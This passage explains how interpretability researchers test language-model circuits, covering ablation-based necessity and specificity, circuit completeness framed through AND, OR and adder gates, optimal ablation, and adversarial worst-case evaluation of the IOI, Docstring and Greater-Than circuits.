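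- necessity, the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and types of unit, as a share of normal accuracy
- the specificity gap, the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits

For example, if a model's accuracy is normally 90% but falls to 70% without the random set and to 25% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 25)/90, or 0.5.

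The main experiments used zero ablation. Li and Subramani then repeated the removals, using means computed over altered versions of the task's prompts as the replacement values. RelP in the table is a variant of attribution patching that uses different rules to compute the slopes.

| Units and search method | Median reuse | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap in points, zero | Specificity gap in points, mean |
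|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts, but removing a different task's circuit harmed performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were generally much more specific to their tasks but had little in common across prompts. One exception was the neuron circuit for IOI, whose removal left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

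The component circuits overlapped heavily between tasks. With EAP-IG, two tasks' circuits shared an average of 56% of all the units in either. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 23%, so the choice of search method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Changing the replacement value mattered much less here than in the sufficiency tests. For component circuits, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. One reason may be that these experiments replace a small part of the network, while a sufficiency test replaces nearly all of it. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than KL divergence, since it changes only when the model's top answer changes.

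Li and Subramani mention optimal ablation but didn't run it. It might make component circuits look more specific, because a constant can replace a component that does much the same thing on every prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the token that opens every text, so its output may vary little. But replacing components with their mean outputs also preserves whatever is constant, and this raised the specificity gap for EAP-IG components only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. So either the shared components matter mostly because of what varies across prompts, or their means are poor substitutes. Repeating the removals with fitted constants would help decide between these explanations.

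### What a sufficient circuit can omit

A circuit can be sufficient and still leave out parts that the network uses. Wang and colleagues proposed a strict test of completeness, in which the circuit and the full network should still behave alike after any set of components K is removed from both. They compared their IOI circuit with a simpler one that was about as faithful. Removing random sets, or whole classes of heads, easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But when they searched for the most damaging K, both circuits failed the test by similarly large margins.

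*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) explains such omissions with three kinds of logic gate. Suppose a component B receives input from A1 and A2.

| Gate | When B has its effect | Edges a faithful circuit needs | Edges a complete circuit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | only if both inputs are intact | both | either one |
| OR | if at least one input is intact | either one | both |
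| ADDER | in proportion to the intact inputs | both | both |

Here, a circuit is complete if removing it destroys performance on the task, which is the simpler test from the previous section. Removing only one input of an OR gate does no harm because the other still works, so a complete circuit must contain both. A sufficiency test with a size penalty instead drops one of the two inputs. Which one it drops depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning.

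To find all three kinds of gate, Chen and colleagues have each search minimize the sum of two losses. One measures how much the output of a normal run changes when we corrupt everything outside the circuit. The other measures how much the output of a corrupted run changes when we restore everything outside the circuit. Restoring even one input of an OR gate would switch B back on, so the second loss is lower for circuits that contain both inputs. On IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with the same number of edges, and removing them did more harm. They also varied less between runs. Across 30 runs of Edge Pruning that each produced a 1,000-edge circuit for IOI, two ordinary circuits differed by about 90 more edges, on average, than two circuits from the combined search.

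The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as we would expect from backup heads, while the AND gates tended to join those with different functions. The classification can't identify some relations, such as XOR, which requires exactly one input to be active.

The rule that a faithful circuit needs every edge of an AND gate assumes that ablation switches an input off, but a fitted constant can leave it on. Suppose B outputs 1 only if A1 and A2 are both 1, and that A1 is 1 on half the prompts and A2, independently, on 95%. If we replace A2 with 0, B is wrong on 47.5% of prompts. If we replace it with 1, B copies A1 and is wrong on 2.5%. An optimizer would choose a value near 1, and a search with a size penalty could then drop the edge from A2.

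Under optimal ablation, a sufficient circuit can omit inputs to AND gates as well as OR gates, as long as the missing input rarely changes. Resampling allows much the same omission because it also supplies a 1 most of the time, so B is wrong on just 4.75% of prompts. Choosing each partner prompt to reverse A2 would make B wrong on half the prompts, which would show that the edge matters.

### Best-case and worst-case replacement

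Optimal ablation uses the constant that is best for a circuit on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead look for the prompts and replacement values on which a circuit does worst. For each of three published circuits, they tested all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. The two prompts in a pair usually differ only in the key tokens, but here they could also differ elsewhere, for example in the place and object of an IOI sentence.

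The table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full network's.

| Circuit | Average | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The largest values come from a random sample, so a deliberate search might find higher ones. The figures for the worst 1% are more reliable. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough for a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th-percentile loss is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they conservatively count the pairs as 1,000 samples.

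Optimal ablation is better at rejecting circuits than at confirming them, while worst-case testing is better at confirming them. If a circuit has a high loss even with the best constants, and the optimizer came close to the minimum, then no replacement that ignores the prompt can make the loss low, so the circuit must lack information that the task requires. If the loss stays low even under the worst replacement, the rest of the network hardly matters on the prompts tested.

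A circuit can fail a worst-case test just because the replacement is misleading. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs took their replacement from the same function definition, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the original prompt didn't contain it. This looks like what Li and Janson call spoofing. For Greater-Than, the worst pairs combined a late start year, which allows few answers, with a replacement prompt that allows almost any answer. Even in these pairs, the circuit's top answer always matched the network's.

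The worst IOI pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive on most IOI prompts but respond to romantic objects. If this affects few prompts, Li and Janson's averages could easily hide it.

Fitted constants could help test this explanation. An experimenter could fit them to ordinary IOI prompts, keep them fixed, and measure the loss separately for each kind of object. If the loss were still unusually high on romantic prompts, the circuit would probably lack something the network uses on those prompts. If it fell to the level of the other prompts, misleading replacement values would be the more likely cause of the original high loss.
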